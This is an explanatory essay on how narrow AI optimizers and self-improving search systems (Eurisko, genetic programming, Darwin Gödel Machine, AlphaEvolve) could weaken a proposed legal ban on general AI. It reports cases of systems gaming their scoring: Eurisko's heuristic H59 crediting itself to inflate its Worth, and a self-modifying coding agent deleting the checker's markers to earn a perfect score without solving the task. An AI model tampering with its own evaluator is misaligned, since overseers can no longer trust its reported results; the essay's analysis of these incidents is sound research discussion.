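# Narrow AI that designs chips, code and training methods, and what it means for a ban on general AI

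## The proposed ban and the systems it permits

Engineers use specialized search programs to lay out computer chips, speed up the code that runs on them, and choose the settings for training AI models. Each program works in one technical domain. A general-purpose system such as a large language model can draft a contract or debug a program, and it can often do tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it. Several proposals for governing AI would prohibit or heavily restrict general systems once they are highly capable and can act on their own, while leaving narrow systems under lighter rules. But some narrow systems produce parts and methods that developers use to build general ones. A law could therefore restrict general systems while still permitting some of the tools that make them cheaper to build.

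Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies), has worked out one such proposal in unusual legal detail. In the March 2025 version of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre takes AGI, normally short for artificial general intelligence, to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre sees the acute danger in systems that combine all three properties, acting without human direction and with great competence over a wide range of tasks.

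### What counts as strong

Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* contain a test for "strong" in each property, with examples on both sides of the line.

A system has strong autonomy if it performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots have strong autonomy. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and image classifiers do not.

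A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't deliberately trained for, and can learn new ones to a significant degree. GPT-4 meets these criteria, as does MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned several board games and dozens of video games without knowing their rules in advance. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not meet them, and neither do self-driving cars or image generators.

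A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best. A general model must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 count as strong, while GPT-4 and Siri do not.

Under the last test, a program with a single task needs expert performance only on that task, so almost any narrow system worth using will be strong in intelligence. The wording of the autonomy test also covers what someone could easily make a system do, so a developer cannot escape it by shipping a passive model that a few lines of extra code would turn into an agent. That wording is missing from the version of the test in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), which came out a month earlier.

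### Liability and safe harbors

Aguirre takes the American default to be fault-based liability, which requires an injured person to show that the defendant did something wrong. Aguirre would class creating and operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system as "abnormally dangerous". Its developer would then be strictly liable, owing damages for harm from the system or its outputs even if no one had been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so the injured person could recover the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

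A safe harbor returns the developer to fault-based liability. It is not immunity. Developers can claim one on any of several grounds:

- The system is weak, i.e. roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow: it has a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks, for which its makers specifically designed and trained it.
- It is passive, meaning that even after modest modification it can do very little without direct human involvement.
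- The developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable, or show that the expected harm is negligible.
- The computation used to train and run it stays below a threshold, at least ten times lower than the caps described below.

A system needs to meet only one ground, so a narrow system can qualify even if it is superhuman at its task and runs entirely unattended. For the computation ground, Keep The Future Human requires only credible estimates. For the others, the developer prepares a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and an agency or accredited auditor approves it. All the grounds concern the system itself, not what somebody later builds with its output.

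### The risk tiers

Alongside liability, Aguirre proposes licensing rules in five tiers. A system covered by a safe harbor can still be subject to its tier's requirements.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
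| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority over the developer | Approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent safety audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the bound, plus requirements such as controllability and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

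A narrow optimizer that outperforms human engineers and works through thousands of designs without supervision would, on a plain reading, be strong in two of the properties, intelligence and autonomy, which puts it in RT-2. Its developer would have to register it before training, and before deployment the authorities of every country where it can be used would have to approve the safety case and the audits, which include attempts to break the system with and without access to its internals. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what should stay legal, Aguirre puts narrow, controllable systems such as the Go program AlphaGo among the least problematic, but warns that systems combining two of the properties carry higher risk and will take major efforts to manage.

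RT-2 leaves two points unclear that matter for tools that speed up AI development. The first is what counts as deployment, which the appendixes do not define. A company that runs an optimizer only on its own machines, for its own engineers, could argue that it has deployed nothing and only has to register. The second is what "major harm" covers. The more natural reading is harm that the optimizer itself does, which is very little for a program that arranges blocks on a chip, though a regulator might count its contribution to somebody's later and more dangerous system.

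"Ban" is also a slightly loose word for how the proposal treats systems strong in all three properties. Only RT-4 is a flat prohibition. RT-3 is a licensing regime with very demanding conditions. The Future of Life Institute's version is stricter still and requires the developer to prove mathematically that the system is controllable, including that it will never resist being turned off. The institute also holds that the companies building AGI have produced no evidence of having solved the control problem. If so, RT-3 amounts to a ban for as long as that remains true.

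### The caps

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these done per second. Aguirre would cap training at a total of 10^27 FLOP and the rate at which a model runs at 10^20 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

These caps are high. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computation in AI, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap. An undisclosed run may have been larger, since developers usually keep their figures secret and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The thresholds already in law, which trigger obligations rather than a prohibition, are lower, at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York, according to *Explaining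 frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

A model can also be very strong without coming near the cap. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. If lawmakers set the threshold of the safe harbor for low computation as high as Aguirre allows, at 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for operation, some frontier models might fall below it, although Aguirre counts more of the computation behind a model than developers customarily do.

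### What goes into a large model

A training run turns a network of arbitrary numbers into a working model. The network contains up to trillions of adjustable values, its weights. The computer takes a batch of data, for instance passages of text, has the network predict each next word, and measures the error. It then calculates, for every weight, which small change would have reduced the error, makes those changes and moves to the next batch. For an ordinary language model the arithmetic comes to roughly

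C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data. A trillion weights and twenty trillion tokens give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. How long this takes depends on the hardware:

T = C / (n × p × u),

with n chips, each capable of p operations per second at its peak, of which the run achieves a fraction u. These few quantities are enough to show where each kind of optimizer does its work.

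The chips are accelerators, processors specialized for doing huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Better design raises p, or lowers the price of a given p. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's 2022 H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 P100 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. One stage of design is layout, in which engineers decide where on the silicon each block of circuitry goes. The distances between blocks affect the chip's speed, power use and size.

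Kernels determine much of u. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an accelerator. Chips seldom reach their peak because their arithmetic units sit idle while data moves from memory, and a well-written kernel orders the work to reduce this idle time. The gain can be worth a lot of money, since Epoch AI found that chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown.

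C itself is not fixed either, because a developer can reach the same competence with less arithmetic by improving the hyperparameters, the algorithms, or the choice and cleaning of the data. Hyperparameters are settings outside the learning process, such as the batch size and the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. A poor choice of hyperparameters can waste a large part of a run or make it fail. The algorithms are chiefly the network's architecture and the rule that converts errors into weight changes.

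Suppose a developer has 320,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and uses 40% of that peak. A run at the cap of 10^27 FLOP then takes about 90 days. Kernels that raise utilization to 44% shorten the run to 82 days, but it still uses 10^27 FLOP, so the developer is as close to the legal limit as before. A better training algorithm, by contrast, increases the capability the developer can get within the limit.

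### Propose, score, keep, repeat

The systems that improve these ingredients have quite different internal designs, but they share a loop. To speed up a kernel for matrix multiplication, for example, the optimizer generates a candidate, perhaps by altering an existing program. Another program, the evaluator, runs the candidate on test inputs, rejects it if the answers differ from those of a trusted version, and otherwise records its running time. The optimizer keeps the fastest candidates, derives new ones from them, and repeats the process, often thousands of times.

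In chip layout, the candidate is an arrangement of blocks, and the evaluator estimates quantities such as total wire length. In a hyperparameter search, the candidate is a set of values, and the evaluator is a short training run whose final error is the score. A learned optimizer is a trained model that replaces the hand-written rule for updating weights. The same process produces it, and its score is how well other networks learn when they use it. Candidates can come from random changes, a trained network or a language model that writes new code.

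The loop's results depend heavily on the evaluator. If the tests for a kernel cover too few cases, the loop can select a program that is fast but wrong. The evaluator must also use little enough compute to run many times, which is why these methods did well early on in problems where a computer can check an answer in seconds or minutes. The score doesn't measure what a program will be used for, and a faster matrix multiplication helps a general-purpose model as well as one that folds proteins.

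### The argument

With the rules and the loop in place, the case against the proposed ban can be stated step by step.

1. The proposal restricts a system according to its own autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the computation that goes into it.
2. A narrow optimizer lacks generality. The proposal therefore permits it, subject to whatever its tier requires.
3. Its products, such as chip layouts, kernels, training settings and update rules, are inputs to the building of general models, and better inputs reduce the time, money or computation needed.
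4. The tiers and safe harbors place no limit on using a permitted system's products to build a general model. (Aguirre does remark that it would be wise to forbid systems that can autonomously improve themselves, but a chip-layout program does not obviously fit that description.)
5. Some developers want to build the restricted combination, or to get as close to it as the law allows.
6. Therefore a permitted system can help produce the restricted combination.

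Aguirre's case for narrow tools supports the third step. Keep The Future Human recommends giving scientists powerful narrow AI because it can greatly speed up fields such as medicine without AGI, and the same reasoning seems to apply to chip design and the training of neural networks. Aguirre also expects that companies facing a cap on computation would put their resources into improving smaller systems. They would want these optimizers for that work, so the ban could increase demand for them.

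"Help produce" can mean two different things. In the weak version, the restricted combination arrives sooner or more cheaply than it would have without narrow optimizers, while people and general models still do much of the work. Any positive effect is enough to make this true, but the same is true of ordinary compilers and power stations, which also make AI cheaper, and nobody takes that as an objection to a ban on dangerous AI. The weak version becomes interesting if the effect is large, or if each round of improvement makes the next one easier.

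According to the strong version, a collection of permitted narrow optimizers, each confined to its own domain, could take development from present technology to the restricted combination, with little human invention and no general system doing the research. This assumes that an automatic search with a fixed score can take every necessary step, which there is good reason to doubt. Someone has to decide what is worth scoring, obtain the data, pay for the data centers, and notice when a line of research has stopped producing results. But the strong version is not absurd, because a narrow tool can produce something general. Developers obtained broadly capable language models largely by reducing one number, the error in predicting text, and a narrow search can work on reducing that same number.

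Neither version involves breaking the rules. An optimizer that meets its tier's conditions is legal, and so is using its output. A system strong in all three properties is in RT-3, or in RT-4 if it exceeds a cap, whatever tools the developer used to build it. The question is whether the restriction still works in practice once such systems have become easier to build.

Enforcement in Aguirre's scheme depends on large amounts of computation being scarce and conspicuous. According to Epoch AI, TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for etching them. Keep The Future Human would require American developers to register every run above 10^25 FLOP, and would require regular remote permission for any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about a thousand H100s. These checks would have few places to cover if a dangerous system needed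 a hundred thousand chips, but many more if better kernels and algorithms reduced that number towards a thousand. Below about a thousand, the cluster rule would no longer apply. Aguirre anticipates part of this problem by allowing the scheme's international agency to lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. However, the agency would first have to learn of the improvements, and developers have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

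## Eurisko and genetic programming

The strong version of the argument depends on automatic searches that keep producing improvements with little human help. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began building one in 1976. He wanted the program, Eurisko, to discover new concepts in any technical field whose basic terms he had typed in, and better rules for making discoveries. People still cite it in arguments about self-improving programs, partly because it did remarkably well for a while and then stopped.

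### How Eurisko worked

Lenat had learned why the rules matter from an earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician). AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as exploring a concept by finding examples of it. Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM progressed from sets to numbers, arithmetic and primes, but stalled after about 200 discoveries. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that the heuristics suited set theory but not number theory, so a successor would have to find new heuristics as it went along.

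To make that possible, Lenat stored concepts and heuristics in the same form, so a heuristic that can modify concepts can also modify heuristics. His *EURISKO* (1983) describes each as a record with named slots. The record for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, has slots for the kinds of weapon it belongs to, the damage it does, and its Worth, a number between 0 and 1000. A heuristic's record has slots for when it applies, the actions it takes, and its Worth.

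The program ran three nested loops:

1. It picked a topic, such as games or number theory. Every topic had an agenda, a list of tasks with a rating for each and the reasons behind the rating.
2. It checked whether the reasons for the top task still held. If the rating fell below that of the next task, the task moved down the list. Otherwise work on it began.
3. It collected the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to more general concepts, and ran those whose conditions held, until the time or memory for the task ran out. These heuristics created or altered concepts and added new tasks to the agendas.

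In one run Eurisko rewrote a heuristic labelled H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and Eurisko had another heuristic for generalizing anything with such a record, so it replaced an AND between H12's conditions with an OR. The new version passed the preliminary test of relevance much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It applied the new rules only some of the time, tracked their performance, and eventually kept two.

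### The fleets and the circuits

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game whose national tournament gave each player a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. A ship had about fifty parameters and a fleet could have a hundred ships, so nobody could try every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what most human players used. Eurisko altered the fleets, fought simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided the next alterations. This took 1,300 hours of computing and, according to Johnson, about 10,000 battles.

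The fleet that won in 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships in four exchanges of fire and sank 19 of the enemy's 20. The organizers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and had no armor. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time, and he stopped entering.

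Lenat did a good deal of the work himself. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He divides the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and the program, and says neither could have won alone. This split is his impression, since he never ran Eurisko without his pruning for comparison. He credits the program with all the innovative designs, which largely exploited loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. Eurisko was scored on winning the game, so it could use tricks that would not help a real navy.

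Eurisko's circuit work is more relevant to AI hardware. The program searched for components of three-dimensional chips, which stack layers of circuitry. It generated a device, worked out its output for each input, checked whether the results matched a known function, and judged whether the device was smaller, faster or easier to make than existing ones. At first it worked with electric fields and regions of treated silicon, and it soon rediscovered standard parts such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor advising on the project, decided this was too detailed, and the team switched to conduction paths. Eurisko then produced a compact device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets. Some designs were impractical,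 such as a memory cell that, according to Johnson, worked most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip.

### Why it stalled

AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lenat came to think that this had worked because mathematical ideas happen to be short expressions in Lisp, an advantage he had not planned. A small change to the code for one useful idea therefore often gives the code for another. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a sensible, more general concept. But as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, random changes mostly produced rubbish.

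Some heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long, which made them hard to change usefully. Lenat broke them up into many specialized slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the changes began to produce useful heuristics again. Lenat and Brown conclude in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that the choice of representation is crucial to discovery, and they ask where the meaning of the discovered concepts really resides. This question weakens claims of self-improvement, because if much of the power lay in a notation that people had devised, Eurisko could keep improving only as long as that notation remained suitable. Eurisko did define some new slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics, but it still depended on Lenat.

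Eurisko's results in mathematics were modest. Starting from about 200 concepts, it considered another thousand in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none of these was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Eurisko's changes to its own code were mostly useless or harmful, though a few saved time. Lenat had also put the control loops into editable records so that the program could improve them, but every change it made there introduced bugs.

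Another obstacle was that heuristics could inflate their own scores. One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its Worth. Heuristics could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard Lenat added, so he finally prevented them from changing a small part of the code. A search that can edit its own evaluator can get a high score more easily that way than by doing good work, which limits how much of itself such a program can safely rewrite.

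There is little independent evidence on any of this. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), an MIT paper about a successor program called Cyrano, observes that AM's apparent promise was not borne out. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, complained that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had confirmed Lenat's results. The tournament wins were public, but the account of how Eurisko achieved them comes mostly from Lenat.

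### Genetic programming

Genetic programming relies on large numbers of random changes, rather than on heuristics that decide what to change, as Eurisko did. John Koza, another Stanford computer scientist, developed it from the late 1980s. Each candidate program is a tree. In the tree for (x × x) + 1, the plus sign is at the top, and the multiplication and the number 1 are branches below it. An evaluator runs every program and gives it a fitness score. Programs with better scores are more likely to become parents. Crossover swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of another, and mutation replaces a branch with a random one.

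Suppose the goal is a program that outputs 1, 3 and 7 when x is 0, 1 and 2. Fitness here is the total error, so lower is better. A population of four might develop like this:

| Generation | Program | Origin | Outputs | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x + 1 | Random | 1, 2, 3 | 5 |
| 0 | x × x | Random | 0, 1, 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | Random | 2, 2, 2 | 7 |
| 0 | x − 1 | Random | −1, 0, 1 | 11 |
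| 1 | x + 1 | Copy of the best | 1, 2, 3 | 5 |
| 1 | (x × x) + 1 | Crossover | 1, 2, 5 | 3 |
| 1 | x | Crossover | 0, 1, 2 | 8 |
| 1 | x + 2 | Mutation | 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

The crossover swapped the x in x + 1 with the whole of x × x, producing one child that was better than both parents and one that was worse. If the next crossover replaces the 1 in (x × x) + 1 with the whole of x + 1, the result is (x × x) + (x + 1), which has no error. The procedure uses no algebra. It works here because the answer is short and its parts are useful on their own, much as with AM's Lisp code.

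Koza's most impressive results were analog circuits. Each tree was a set of instructions for growing a circuit from a very simple one, such as inserting a capacitor or splitting a wire, and a standard circuit simulator scored the results. In the mid-1990s Koza and his colleagues evolved a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones, with the ladder-like structure that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917. The program was not given the patented design, though people had chosen the components, the instructions and the scoring.

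These runs required a great deal of simulation, with populations of up to 640,000 circuits evolving over dozens of generations on 64 processors running at 80 MHz. Koza later had a cluster of 1,000 Pentium computers at 350 MHz, which provided nearly seventy times as many clock cycles per day. That was a lot of computation for the time, but a full year on the cluster comes to only about 10^19 cycles. Even at several operations per cycle, this is millions of times less than Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP, so such a cap would not have restricted the work.

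In an experiment published in 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. He used an FPGA, a chip that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, using a patch of 100 cells and no clock. A computer loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it the tones and scored the output. After two or three weeks and some thousands of generations, Thompson had a circuit that worked. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he held them at a fixed value. It also performed worse on a different part of the same chip. The circuit evidently relied on physical effects particular to that patch of silicon, which designers normally take care to exclude. A manufacturer needs designs that work on every copy of a chip and over a range of temperatures,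 so its evaluator has to test for this, and each test slows the search.

### The argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would soon outstrip everyone else. Yudkowsky called this a "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange, in which Eurisko served as a test case.

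Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. On his account, it stalled because it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search space. Its changes to itself came from blind variation or simple rules, and each improvement led to too few others. He compared this with a compiler that optimizes its own code. The new compiler runs faster, but running it on itself again produces no further improvement. His general claim, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, was that a process that can significantly improve other processes will either flatline or foom (improve explosively) when applied to itself. Eurisko flatlined, but on this view that is little evidence about how a system with better insight would perform.

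Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own conclusion that AI researchers overrate architecture and that programs learn slowly because they know so little. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) estimates that Eurisko knew about ten thousand things and that a six-year-old knows about a billion. Lenat was by then building Cyc, a huge hand-built database of common sense, which he expected to learn mostly on its own from about 1994. Hanson argued that if Lenat was right about knowledge, a sudden takeoff from a clever new architecture is less plausible.

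We can't tell from Eurisko's record whether it lacked insight or knowledge. Either would produce a program that soon stops producing good ideas, and nobody ran the same program with a hundred times the knowledge. Yudkowsky's choice of flatline or foom also leaves out the possibility that improvements keep coming but get steadily harder to find, in which case progress could be slow for a long time.

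Later events did not fully support Yudkowsky or Hanson. Cyc did not take over its own education in 1994. Large language models did acquire enormous knowledge, as Lenat had wanted, but from ordinary text and with fairly simple architectures. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, takes Hanson's admiration for Cyc as a sign that he expected each skill to need its own custom engineering. Large language models did not come about that way, but they didn't get their abilities by rewriting themselves either.

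### Agents that rewrite their own code

A language model gives a self-modifying program much of what Eurisko lacked, because it can read long code and propose sensible changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built such a program in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, such proofs are impossible to find for most changes, so the Darwin version tests each change on programming tasks instead.

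The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with two tools, for running commands and editing files. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and those with few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Even poor agents keep some chance of becoming parents, because a change that does not help now may make a helpful one possible later.

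After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real Python repair jobs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agents did not improve the process of changing them. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. Both did worse, which is fairly good evidence that self-modification helped. The new features also carried over to other models and tasks.

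However, the starting agent was deliberately basic, so some of the gain was only catching up with existing agents. Anthropic had already reported 49% on SWE-bench for the same Claude model in a simple agent its engineers wrote by hand. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues saved money by testing weaker agents on fewer tasks.

The system could rewrite its tools, instructions and working procedures. The language model inside the agent stayed fixed, as did the tests and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The system also produced a modern counterpart to H59. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that took part in the work, reported an experiment that scored agents on whether they falsely claimed to have used their tools. One agent removed the markers that the checking program relied on and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

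Researchers have since loosened some of the fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search with a measure taken over an agent's whole line of descent. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents, a 2026 system by Zhang and others, goes furthest. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, with gains across several domains. In Eurisko, that kind of change produced only bugs.

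It is still uncertain whether such gains level off. Eighty rounds is a short run, and the starting and final scores do not show how fast the agents were still improving at the end. There is some reason to expect a plateau while the model stays fixed, because better tools can help it use its abilities, but the same model has to produce the later improvements. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, which would remove that limit. They left this for future work because it takes so much computation.

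## Evolving code with language models: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a language model to rewrite an agent's own code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the same kind of search to other programs, including some that schedule work in Google's data centers and others that train its Gemini models. It is one of the best-documented cases of an automatic optimizer speeding up the development of general AI. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, a general model, to propose changes, so it is debatable whether the system is itself narrow, but the size of its effects matters either way.

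### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Koza's rules for altering programs did not depend on what a program was for. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2023, replaced such rules with a language model. The model was given some of the best functions found so far and wrote a new one, which FunSearch ran and kept if it scored well. The team used FunSearch to find new mathematical constructions and new rules for packing items into bins as they arrive.

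Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a much less restricted successor:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Evaluation | At most 20 minutes on one CPU | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
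| Models | Small; larger ones gave no benefit | Leading models; stronger ones help |
| Prompt | Earlier solutions only | Also instructions, background and test results |
| Metrics | One | Several at once |

The change in evaluation is probably the most important one for AI development. Twenty minutes on one CPU is not enough to train a useful neural network, and a CPU can't measure how fast a kernel runs on a TPU.

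### The loop

The user supplies a program that works, even if poorly, and an evaluator that scores it with one or more numbers, where higher is better. Special comments in the program mark the start and end of the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the program stays fixed and connects those blocks to the evaluator.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the process with a program that trains an image classifier. One round goes like this:

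1. The database supplies a parent program and a few others as inspiration.
2. AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions. In the example, an earlier classifier has an accuracy of 79.6% and the current one 86.2%. The prompt can also include equations, research papers, or advice that a language model wrote and that AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.
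3. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of an exact passage to find and the code to put in its place. Here it doubles the number of blocks in the network from three to six, and replaces the update rule Adam with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.
4. The evaluator tries the new program on small, easy tests. Only programs that do well go on to harder and more expensive ones.
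5. The new program enters the database with its scores.

Many rounds run at the same time. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly produced many suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.

If the database always supplied the best program, the search would soon produce minor variations on a single idea, so AlphaEvolve's database combines two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs into kinds and keeps the best of each, so an unusual program can survive even if its overall score is mediocre. The island method keeps several populations that evolve mostly apart. In the commercial version, MAP-Elites tracks the best program on each metric, according to Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring several metrics often improves results even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that are good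 in different ways give the model more varied examples to work from.

### Forty-eight multiplications

The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method can be applied twice to 4×4 matrices by treating each as a 2×2 arrangement of blocks, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years nobody found a method that needed fewer and also worked recursively on larger matrices, except in special number systems. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaTensor found one that needed 47, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for complex numbers.

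AlphaEvolve searched for this method indirectly, by evolving a program that looks for such methods. Each one corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication per term, so the program searches for short sums. The starting program was a standard optimizer that reduces an error step by step. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the fewest terms it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the entries to whole or half numbers to make sure the answer was exact. The final program took 15 successive edits, which changed the update rule, the starting values, the error function and the hyperparameters, all of which developers also adjust when they train a neural network.

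The search improved on the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes, though for 3×3 matrices it only matched the 23 multiplications known since 1976. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record.

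The 48-multiplication method does little to speed up AI training in this form. It saves one multiplication in 49, but it uses complex multiplications, each of which takes at least three real ones, and neural networks use real numbers. The result is better evidence of what the search can find than of any speedup.

### What it did for Google's computers

Google's gains came from more ordinary problems. Its scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while half of its processors are free, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity is then stranded. AlphaEvolve found this rule for scoring a machine:

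score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the fraction of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, although Borg also weighs other objectives. For a job that needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, two machines might compare as follows:

| Machine | Free capacity | c | m | Score | Left over if chosen |
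|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 core, 48 GB |

Machine A gets the job, and it still has room for another of the same kind. Machine B would have been left with plenty of memory but only one core. The last two terms in the formula account for most of the difference between the two machines, since their sum is 2 when c and m are equal and grows as c and m move apart.

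The team scored candidate rules in a simulator, using past records of Google's workloads, and then tested the best one on recent data not used in the search. Once Google deployed it everywhere, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing resources across its fleet. By the time of Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year. The team chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it. The 0.7% covers all of Google's computing, and Novikov and colleagues don't say how much of that is AI.

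The improvement to Gemini's training is more directly relevant. To multiply large matrices, a kernel cuts them into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip, and what else the kernel has to do. Engineers either search for a good size every time a shape changes, which interrupts their work, or write a general rule by hand, which is difficult. AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule for an important kernel in Gemini's training, scoring each candidate by its running time on real TPUs. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users and used half for the search and half to test the result. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule.

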